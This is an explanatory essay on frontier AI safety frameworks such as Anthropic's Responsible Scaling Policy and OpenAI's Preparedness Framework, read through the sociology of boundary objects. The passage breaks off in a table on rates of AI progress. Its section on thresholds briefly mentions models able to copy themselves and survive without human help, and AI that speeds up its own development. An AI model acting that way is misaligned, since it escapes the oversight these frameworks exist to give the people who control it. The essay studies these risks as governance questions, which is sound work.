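# Frontier safety frameworks as boundary objects between AI companies, regulators and the public

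## What frontier safety frameworks are and who reads them

A frontier safety framework is a document that an AI company writes and publishes to set out which dangerous capabilities it will test for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks deal with severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack well-defended computer systems. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international survey of the science of AI safety, call the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use. They also say it is uncertain how effective the frameworks are, partly because outsiders have had little chance to check whether companies follow them.

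Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) dated the first version of its own 18 December 2023 and called it "a living document". In May 2024, sixteen companies pledged at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such a framework, and four more joined them later. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was out by August 2024, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had put forward the idea in 2023, compared the three existing policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the known frameworks in 2025.

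METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have not published a framework, among them Mistral in France and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in China. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, were still urging Mistral, Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a full framework.

### The if-then commitment

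The basic unit of most frameworks is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the company will have stated protections in place. Help with biological weapons is the standard example. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reached it required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Models below the threshold needed only the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

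Anthropic (2026) explains the conditional form as a way to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but might emerge quickly. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can also both accept a conditional commitment, since the sceptic does not expect it to take effect.

In practice, some developers acted because they could not rule out that the condition had been met. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for some models in May 2025 without having established that they had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards that year on similar grounds. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber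 capabilities* (2026) likewise reports that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### What a framework contains

OpenAI's 21-page *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the usual parts and begins with the risks it covers. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or beyond repair. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other companies cover different risks. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, while Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

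Capability thresholds are the levels at which a framework calls for stronger protections. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, it says it will halt further development. The company had no Critical model in April 2025. It first designated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, for Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

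Companies concerned about the same risk word their thresholds differently. Anthropic's threshold, in the May 2025 version, covered deploying a weapon as well as making one, while OpenAI's High threshold covers only making one. Google DeepMind asks whether a model's help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm at a severe scale. None of these companies attaches a number to "significantly" or "meaningful". Microsoft also defines its thresholds in words, and defends them by saying that they "offer important flexibility". xAI and Magic are the exceptions, and rely heavily on scores in standard tests.

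OpenAI checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running automated tests with pass marks set in advance. If it wants more evidence, it adds slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. The final finding depends on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" as well as the pass marks.

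Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, and restricting access. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against a model causing harm on its own, and security controls against theft. It says its lists of safeguards are examples, not a checklist of what it will apply to a given launch.

The framework also sets out who decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

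The advisory group also recommends changes to the text, and leadership decides on them. The people whom the framework constrains can therefore rewrite it, subject to the board, and they often do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models had begun to approach or reach the critical thresholds the company had imagined years earlier.

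Only half of the frameworks have every part. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies and found all nine in those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The count for each element is as follows:

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
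| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capability | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

By this count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, so their frameworks lack the usual "if" condition. All twelve companies allow for changes to their frameworks.

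### What the authors wanted

Two accounts of what the frameworks are for come from people who wrote them. Anthropic published one, its "theory of change", in February 2026 with the third version of its policy. The other is by Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such frameworks and later led the drafting of that third version. Both are retrospective and date from a time when Anthropic and Karnofsky had a controversial revision to explain, so they are better evidence of how the two now justify the frameworks than of what everyone involved believed in 2023. The accounts overlap a good deal, and together they describe a framework as a single text with several audiences.

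The closest audience is the company's own staff. Anthropic wanted an "internal forcing function", meaning that if a launch depends on a safeguard, people across a growing organisation will treat that safeguard as urgent. Karnofsky's first goal is the same. He thinks it never required an ironclad promise, because it was enough that a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly linked with safety.

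Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", expecting that publishing a policy would push its competitors to publish similar ones, which might in time become industry standards or feed into law. Karnofsky's second goal focuses more on lawmakers. He saw the frameworks as a testbed, because a legislature can more easily require a practice that several large companies already follow, or at least endorse.

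Both accounts also include building agreement about the risks themselves, among a wider audience that includes researchers, other developers and governments that doubt the danger. Anthropic thought that when it reached a capability threshold, it would protect its own models and use its test results to try to persuade others to act too. Karnofsky's third goal is common knowledge of the risks and possible remedies.

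Anthropic's fourth aim concerned partnership with governments. Anthropic expected that some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would be more than any single company could provide, and hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

Anthropic's assessment of its own theory is mixed. It credits the policy with improving classifiers and with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and it sees the policy's influence in new laws that require companies to publish frameworks. But the policy largely failed to produce agreement about risks, because the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than the company had expected, and government action came slowly. Anthropic is assessing itself, so its account calls for some caution, but the pattern is plausible. An unclear threshold can still lead a cautious company to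 protect its own models, but it is much less useful for convincing a government that doubts the danger.

Karnofsky adds that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal of the policy, although many readers thought it was. Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment in the 2026 revision.

### What each reader needs

OpenAI names some of its intended readers when it says it wants accountability so that "the public, governments, and our industry peers" can trust it to follow the policy. One of the policy's central promises, that OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High threshold until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized", shows what these readers and the company's own staff need from the text.

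To carry out that promise, an engineer needs to know which models to test, when in training to test them, and what result counts as a pass, so "sufficiently" has to become a figure before launch. OpenAI's framework specifies some of this. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release and significant agents it uses only internally, and it requires the staff who choose a safeguard to also choose how to measure it and what level it must reach.

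Executives need room for judgment because they must decide about models that nobody had seen when the company wrote the policy. Karnofsky defends this flexibility on safety grounds. He argues that a rigid promise based on a wrong forecast can commit a company to burdensome measures that protect little, and that staff may then follow the letter of the promise while ignoring its purpose. An executive reads "sufficiently" as a sign that someone with authority will have to make a decision.

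A regulator wants to compare a company's conduct with its framework, and preferably with other companies' frameworks as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers. Companies have responded with compliance frameworks, which are separate documents written to meet legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published one, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

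Outside critics read the frameworks to find out what a company has ruled out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, finds the commitments too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or to determine afterwards whether it kept them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 version, argues more narrowly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Members of the public who never read the frameworks probably learn what a company has promised from critics like these or from news reports.

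### Three senses of "binding"

Arguments about the frameworks often turn on whether they are binding, and people use the word in three senses.

The promises a company makes in its framework can be legally enforceable. California's Senate Bill 53, which the National Law Review describes as the first broad state law on the safety of advanced AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a company that ignores its published framework may face action by the state. It is less clear how far the law applies to the older voluntary documents, since OpenAI, for one, carries only the "relevant parts" of its approach over into its compliance framework.

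Company procedure can also make a promise binding. OpenAI's staff must submit test results to the advisory group whether or not any law requires it, and employees can report violations, which the company commits to investigating and correcting. Such procedures have real force inside an organisation, but its leadership can change them.

Finally, a promise can bind a company because breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Karnofsky's forcing function depends on this, and so does part of Anthropic's current policy. The policy requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals that are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress towards them. An executive could truthfully call such a goal nonbinding while an engineer works hard to meet it. But reputation only constrains a company if outsiders can recognise a broken promise, and Bengio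 and colleagues find that public information is scarce and that no standard external audits exist. Vague wording weakens the constraint further by making it harder to tell whether a company has met its own standard.

An engineer, a chief executive, a state official and a critic may therefore all rely on the promise that risks will be "sufficiently minimized", and each may take it to require something different. Sociologists call a thing a boundary object when several groups use it together without agreeing on what it means, and they have found that such objects are often useful. The loose wording of frontier safety frameworks may help these groups act together, or it may hide that they have never agreed on what the companies must do.

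## The theory of boundary objects and its rivals

The idea of a boundary object comes from Star and Griesemer's (1989) *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. The museum's scientists depended on people who had little interest in their theories. Star and Griesemer used the museum to show how people can work together without first agreeing on what they are doing, contrary to the common view that such agreement is necessary.

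### What people wanted from the museum

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and made the zoologist Joseph Grinnell its first director. Grinnell wanted to extend Darwin's theory, which said little about the environmental forces that drive natural selection. He hoped to identify them by recording which animals lived where, and under what conditions, over many decades, and he needed many collectors to do it. He also wanted Berkeley to become a "center of authority" on the West Coast, since western biologists were still struggling for recognition from their eastern colleagues.

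Alexander saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a careful record of it. She had little interest in the theory itself. She paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, approved spending in detail, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. Other amateur collectors shared her wish to preserve California. They enjoyed the expeditions and hoped that a link with professional science would make their conservation work more credible.

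The trappers who supplied rare animals mostly wanted money, though some might swap an animal the scientists valued for a less interesting one they could eat. Alexander complained about a trapper named Knowles, who sold skins with broken skulls to her and resented the extra care she demanded. The university's administrators wanted prestige and funding. Alexander was annoyed when the university president praised the museum in terms of the dollars involved, and Grinnell told her to "consider his limitations".

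Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to two things. People who borrow their idea often forget one of them, strict method. Grinnell told collectors to record the exact place of capture, including the altitude and county, to describe the habitat in a notebook with a standard format, and to mind their punctuation. An amateur could follow these rules without knowing any evolutionary theory, because they covered only how to collect. A biologist could then compare the results with specimens from another place or another decade. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label a specimen is "just dead meat". Grinnell also had to keep the rules simple enough for someone camping in the wilderness, or the collectors would not have followed them.

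The other factor was a set of things that each group could use in its own way, most clearly the specimens. Alexander and the amateurs considered a well-preserved animal with a good label a success in itself, because it saved a piece of California. Grinnell used the specimens as raw material for lists of the species found at each location. He turned the lists into maps and laid these over maps of temperature, rainfall and other conditions to work out what limited each species' range. The groups did not have to agree on the real purpose of a specimen. They pooled only the information they needed to share and otherwise worked separately.

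The evidence comes from a single museum that succeeded. Star and Griesemer acknowledge a "managerial bias" in their account, because the university kept the museum administrators' papers in one archive while everyone else's records were scattered. Knowles appears only in a complaint by the woman who paid him. The study makes a good case that people can cooperate for decades without agreeing on why, but it cannot show how often such cooperation works or whether the trappers thought they got a fair deal.

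### The definition and the four types

Star and Griesemer define a boundary object as something that several groups use and that meets each group's need for information. It must be flexible enough to suit each group's purposes and robust enough that they all recognise it as the same thing. Boundary objects are "weakly structured in common use" and become strongly structured when one group works with them alone. A phrase that is equally vague for everyone who uses it therefore does not qualify.

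Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum. They did not mean the list to be complete, and they expected real objects to mix the types. Each has a rough counterpart in the world of frontier safety frameworks:

| Type | What it is | Example at the museum | Rough counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection that people draw on for their own purposes | The library of specimens | A public collection of companies' frameworks |
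| Ideal type | A simplified description that matches no single real case exactly | The concept of a species | A capability threshold |
| Coincident boundaries | A shared outline that each group fills in differently | The map of California | The category of "frontier" models |
| Standardised form | A fixed format for sending information between distant groups | The form collectors filled in for each animal | A system card, the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards |

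A framework most resembles an ideal type. Just as no real animal matches its species description in every detail, no real person exactly matches the user with a basic technical background described in Anthropic's 2025 threshold for biological weapons. Star and Griesemer call an ideal type a "good enough" road map and say that people can adapt it to local conditions because it is fairly vague. An engineer can likewise turn a loosely worded threshold into a specific test, while an official reads it as a general statement of what the company considers dangerous.

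The comparison fails in two ways. Unlike a species description, a safety framework contains promises, and differences in how people interpret it matter more. Two biologists who use the word "species" slightly differently may never notice, but if a company and a regulator disagree about when risks are "sufficiently minimized", the regulator may conclude that the company has broken its word.

Frontier safety frameworks also differ from the museum's boundary objects in how they are made. Star and Griesemer say that the museum's objects emerged as people worked together, and that no individual or group designed them as boundary objects. Even Grinnell's protocols showed signs of bargaining with collectors, and Star and Griesemer write that protocols which merely impose one group's vision on the rest "are sure to fail". Outsiders may influence an AI company's framework, but they do not share control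 of it.

### Star's correction

Over the next two decades the concept spread to management, education, design and other fields, and its meaning became looser. Star objected in a 2010 essay, *This Is Not a Boundary Object* (available in German in her 2017 collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung*). Audiences kept asking her whether everything was a boundary object. She thought they asked because people had reduced the idea to interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups can read the same object differently, which is true of almost anything. Trompette and Vinck had a similar concern in *Revisiting the notion of Boundary Object* (2009) and wanted to keep interpretive flexibility closely tied to infrastructure, the arrangements that support people's work.

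Interpretive flexibility is only one of the three components of Star's model. She illustrates it with a road map that campers use to find a campsite and biologists use to find where animals live.

Another component of the concept is the structure of the shared work. People make and keep a boundary object because they need certain information from each other to get something done, and those needs shape it. For example, a library suits people who want to consult separate items without arguing about how they fit together, while a form suits people who collect the same facts in distant places.

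The remaining component is movement between loose and precise use. The groups share a vague version, each works out a more exact version for its own purposes, and they go back and forth between the two. Star calls this "tacking back-and-forth" and says that later writers often confused it with interpretive flexibility. The two are different because groups can interpret a sentence differently for years without either working out a more exact version.

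Star's best example is an inaccurate map of the brain. David Ferrier, a nineteenth-century British physiologist, applied electric current to the brains of monkeys to find which areas controlled which functions. He had no human subjects, so he copied the areas he had found onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining the traffic of Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. Ferrier's paper was still a great success. Physicians and laboratory scientists could point to the same drawing when talking to each other, and anyone who needed an accurate map, for an operation or a study of brain damage, adapted it. The example supports Star's point that a shared picture can be useful without being accurate. But it also shows how much depended on the adaptation, since a surgeon who relied on Ferrier's drawing alone would have risked operating in the wrong place.

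Star thought the concept worked best at the scale of organisations. When people asked whether a national flag was a boundary object, she replied that it could be in some circumstances, but that noting its many meanings was of limited use to an analyst. She thought it would be more interesting to study the people who make, advertise and distribute flags, and how they work together.

### When administrators standardise the object

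Star also described how boundary objects tend to change over time. Administrators or regulators try to control the movement between loose and precise use, and to make the two versions equivalent. Her example is digital mapping. Older maps often served as boundary objects, with a loose common version and various local ones. Once mapmakers convert them into standard coordinates and databases, the difference between the common and local versions disappears. If the process succeeds, the object becomes a standard or part of the infrastructure, and people stop noticing it.

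Every such system produces leftovers, which end up in categories such as "not elsewhere classified". Star had seen this in nineteenth-century medical records. Doctors who studied epilepsy gave patients' families printed sheets for recording the time and symptoms of each seizure. The families filled them in and wrote in the margins that the patient had eaten too much hot soup or been out in the night air. The form had no place for these remarks, and the doctors ignored them. Star thought that people whose concerns fall outside the categories may begin to work together and create their own boundary objects, which starts the cycle again.

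She thought standardisation could help humanity a great deal, as with efforts to standardise climate data. But she objected to excessive standardisation, and gave electronic surveillance as an example.

Her account suggests that if regulators insist on measurable risk tiers in frontier safety frameworks, companies' duties will probably become clearer, but some dangers will probably be overlooked because they fit no tier. Companies can also avoid some of this pressure by keeping a looser voluntary framework alongside the compliance framework, as OpenAI does.

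### From words to documents

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that "AI safety" is itself a boundary object, and compares two American texts to show how far its meanings diverge. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as protection from harm in the ordinary use of a system, including discrimination. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other.

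People with these different concerns can still act together under the shared phrase. Wang's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil rights, disruption to jobs, biological security and the training of models by foreign actors. Wang also worries about how the phrase is applied to American controls on chip exports. The controls are mostly about competition with China, but calling them safety measures also presents them as protection against catastrophe, and people stop discussing whether the rivalry itself increases the danger. Wang hopes that treating safety as a boundary object will make people argue openly about whose safety is at stake. Vice President Harris did this at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, when she asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

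By Star's standards, this argument works better for the executive order than for the phrase "AI safety". Star doubted that the concept of boundary objects added much to the study of single words, whose many meanings philosophers of language already explain well. "AI safety" clearly has interpretive flexibility, but it has no parts that an engineer could turn into a procedure. The order assigned work to government agencies, and officials with different ideas of safety had to carry it out.

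A framework is like the order in this respect. Its wording is fixed until someone changes it, so two people who disagree can at least point to the same sentence. It assigns tasks to particular staff, and it has a date and a version number, so readers can see what the company has changed. It also has an author whom others can try to hold to it, whereas a general term such as "AI safety" has no text to amend and no author who could break a promise.

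Well before Wang wrote, Gholamreza Emad and Wolff-Michael Roth had applied the concept to educational policy in a 2009 paper that drew on the training of seafarers. The extension is natural because a policy also passes from the people who write it to others who must put it into practice every day. But those who write a policy usually have authority over those who carry it out, and the theory of boundary objects deals less with authority than with cooperation.

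### The objection from power

According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *boundary object*, Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard argued in 2010 that the usual accounts are too mechanical and ignore politics between groups. They wanted researchers to consider who chooses an object and why. Isto Huvila went further, using archaeological reports as his example. He argued that creating a boundary object always expresses, to some degree, hegemony, the dominance of one group over others, so nobody should assume that such an object is neutral or that everyone has consented to it.

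Star and Griesemer had already conceded part of this. They list coercion, silencing and imposing one group's picture on everyone else as other ways of dealing with conflicting views. They also thank an anonymous referee for drawing their attention to conflict and authority in science, and say that Grinnell had to "discipline" his collectors, though not too much.

The objection has more force against safety frameworks than against the museum. A trapper who disliked Grinnell's terms could keep his skins or sell them to someone else, but a member of the public who thinks a company has set a capability threshold too high still bears the risk. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, an online guide to the concept, also points out that an object that works well between two groups may do nothing for another. A framework could help a company's engineers and executives coordinate well and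 still be of little use to a regulator.

### Rival accounts of vagueness

Other scholars have explained how people cooperate despite their disagreements, or how loose language conceals a lack of cooperation. The closest alternative to boundary objects is the trading zone, an idea that the historian of physics Peter Galison borrowed from anthropology in *Image and Logic* (1997). In a trading zone, two peoples can agree on how to exchange goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean. Physicists and engineers did something similar when they built radar during the Second World War. The physicists reduced their theory to simplified rules that the engineers could calculate with, so the engineers did not need to learn the rest.

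Galison emphasizes language. Groups that trade for long enough develop a restricted common language, like the pidgins of trading ports, which may grow into a full language. In Star's model, each group can keep its own meaning indefinitely. If frameworks were creating a trading zone, their vagueness would be temporary, because company staff and government testers would gradually come to use a word such as "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) in the same narrow sense.

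Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, locates the disagreement elsewhere, in people's reasons for a decision. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) he pointed out that judges can agree on the result of a case without agreeing on the theory behind it. People can likewise agree to protect an endangered species even if some have religious reasons and others have economic or ecological ones. Sunstein distinguished such agreement on a specific result or action from agreement on a general principle whose application remains open, as when people all endorse equality but disagree about what it requires.

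An if-then commitment is meant to let people who disagree about the danger agree on what to do if a model reaches a given capability. But if the text does not specify when a model has reached that capability or which safeguards are enough, they have agreed only on a principle, and their disagreement will return with the first difficult case.

Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, was more interested in deliberate vagueness. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), he disputed the assumption that clear communication is always better. A broadly worded mission statement lets people with different aims support the same organisation, and it lets the organisation change course without giving up its stated goals. It also lets leaders disown an interpretation once it becomes inconvenient. The same wording has all these effects, so a company that leaves a threshold vague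 to cope with surprises also gains room to escape it, whether or not it meant to.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a less charitable explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt formal rules and departments because society expects respectable organisations to have them. The rules may fit the actual work badly, so organisations separate the two, which sociologists call decoupling. They keep their goals vague, avoid close inspection, and rely on everyone's good faith. One of their examples was American schools, which can earn their standing through certified teachers and recognised courses while few people examine how much the pupils learn. Decoupling does not require bad intentions, since staff may sincerely value a policy that has little effect on what they do.

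Lauren Edelman studied how employers respond when the law is vague. American civil rights law prohibited discrimination at work but did not specify much about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating special offices and written anti-discrimination rules. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) showed how these structures could demonstrate attention to the law while leaving managers much of their old discretion. Edelman did not dismiss the structures as empty, because the staff of such an office may push for real change. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that courts had begun to accept the structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped decide what the law required of them.

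Edelman's account is probably the most troubling for safety frameworks, since California's Senate Bill 53 holds developers to texts they write themselves. If officials come to treat a well-presented framework as proof of safety, the companies will have set much of their own legal standard.

### Three tests

The same loosely worded sentence can appear in a working boundary object, a strategic ambiguity or a decoupled policy, and in each case it may satisfy several groups. Readers can tell the three apart only by looking at what people do with the text. The three tests below combine parts of these theories for documents that one party writes and others rely on. None of the theorists proposed the tests in this form.

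To pass the test of precision, each group must have an exact version that it works with. The test comes from Star's point about movement between loose and precise use. At the museum, amateurs had maps with trails and campsites, and biologists had maps of the same state with shaded ecological zones. For a framework, the evidence would be an engineer's pass mark, an executive's procedure for approving a launch, a regulator's criteria for an inspection or a critic's grading scheme. Each version must also stay connected to the common text. If engineers run tests that nobody relates to the published threshold, or if a regulator works only from a separate document, the groups no longer share an object. A group that has only the loose sentence fails the test, and this may well be true of the general public.

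The test of joint work is whether people get something done together that they would not have done otherwise. A decoupled policy fails this test even if everyone admires the text. The museum probably passes, since Grinnell could not have collected decades of data alone and the amateurs had no theory to apply to it. However, Star and Griesemer had no similar museum without boundary objects to compare it with. Frameworks are hard to test for the same reason, because a company that adds a safeguard might have added it anyway. The most convincing evidence is an action the company had commercial reasons to avoid, such as delaying a launch, together with records from the time showing that staff or outsiders used the framework to bring it about.

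Loose wording can satisfy everyone only until someone has to give one answer in a particular case. The museum had to decide whether Knowles's broken skulls were good enough, just as a company has to decide whether to release a model. The test of settlement is whether someone other than the author helps to decide such cases. It comes from the critics' concern with power and from the work of Eisenberg and Edelman. If a company writes a promise and then decides alone what it meant, others can only offer opinions. The outsider does not need the final word. A court, a regulator, or an auditor whose findings the company had to answer in public would count, but a committee of the company's own board would not, because it is part of the company.

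The museum only partly passes this last test. Grinnell wrote the rules for specimens and judged whether collectors had met them, but Alexander controlled his budget and had to approve his expeditions, and the amateurs could stop collecting. An object can therefore be a boundary object in Star's sense without fully passing the test of settlement. Grinnell's partners could manage with little formal say because he needed them. Outsiders who rely on a company's framework are in a weaker position if the company can train and release its models without their help.

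## How capability thresholds are turned into tests

Staff cannot directly measure whether a model would "significantly help" an amateur make a biological weapon, so they have to break a threshold like this into smaller questions that an experiment can answer. Someone then has to decide what the answers mean for the threshold. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with a list of changes, so readers can follow how the company has done this.

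### From a sentence to a measurement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) sets out the whole procedure. Staff began with a threat model describing who might use an AI model to cause harm, how they might do it, and which missing ability currently stops them. For the lower of its two thresholds on biological and similar weapons, Anthropic considered people with a basic scientific education but no specialised expertise.

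Anthropic worded the threshold in two ways. The main text covered models that help such people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix said "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. Under the appendix's wording, help with a single stage would be enough. To judge whether a model helped "significantly", Anthropic chose to compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. In a footnote, the company conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

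Testers cannot let amateurs try to build a weapon and count the successes, so they use proxies, which are safer or quicker tasks whose results should track the real danger. Anthropic had a more exact version of its threshold than the loose one available to the public. This was a list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

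A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The policy required staff to test models without their safety training and with additions a realistic attacker might make, such as extra software and further training on the task. Staff also had to forecast whether scores would rise before the next round of tests.

Finally, staff wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether to accept the argument. If they rejected it, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even without proof that it had. Anthropic used this rule when it switched on ASL-3 in May 2025.

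### The move from fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied more on tests and figures chosen in advance. It required staff to test models every three months and to keep a sixfold scaling margin between the tested models and a dangerous one.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under these rules and reported several lapses. Staff finished the latest evaluations three days late, though the company called its definition of the testing interval ambiguous. They replaced the placeholder tasks in the policy's test of autonomy with tasks they thought better, although on one reading of the policy they should have amended it too. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

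Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. The missing techniques seem more serious than the three-day delay, since weak testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. The company concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its policies more flexible. Readers could understand each lapse because they could compare what staff had done with the intervals, tasks and margins in the old policy.

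In the new policy that accompanied the review, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. It asked staff to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of specifying tests in advance. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also downgraded the threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching that threshold had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but under the new policy it would prompt further testing instead.

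Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took the same approach to future safeguards. Earlier versions were meant to list the controls that each level of capability required. The new one recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, without specifying how. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

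### Four wordings of one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed more than most. The threat is that AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems, so that all the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Version 2.1 had two thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one concerned a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress and included a numerical measure.

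Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in the computing power used for training with improvements in method. A better method that matches the effect of ten times the computing power raises effective compute tenfold. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and refinements after the main training contributed a factor of 3, which together make about 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The company would consider the threshold reached if it observed or projected a 1,000-fold rise within one year.

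The number was less certain than it looks because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If the true factor had been 2, the yearly rate would have been about 24, and two years of progress would have come to about 550, less than half the original figure.

In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single test that gave no figure. Anthropic would consider the threshold reached once a model could "compress two years" of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. "Progress" could mean growth in what AI systems can do, in which case capabilities would have to improve twice as fast as before. It could also mean research work, in which case a model that doubled each researcher's productivity would let them do two years' work in one.

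Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) settled on the rate of progress in capabilities as the measure. Version 2.1 had also measured progress rather than effort, so the ambiguity probably arose when Anthropic dropped the figure. Anthropic wrote on its website that the revision did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the policy's change log it described "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

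The choice matters because doubling productivity is much easier than doubling progress. In a footnote, Anthropic gave the example of an ordinary year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Because growth compounds, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which makes effective compute grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

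Now suppose that AI tools double the pace of research on algorithms, while computing power grows as before. In a year, algorithmic efficiency improves 9-fold (3 × 3) and computing power grows 3-fold, so effective compute grows 27-fold. That is three triplings instead of the usual two, so progress is running at 1.5 times the ordinary rate (log 27 ÷ log 9 = 1.5), which is below the threshold.

| Case | Computing power | Efficiency | Effective compute after a year | Rate of progress |
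|---|---|---|---|---|
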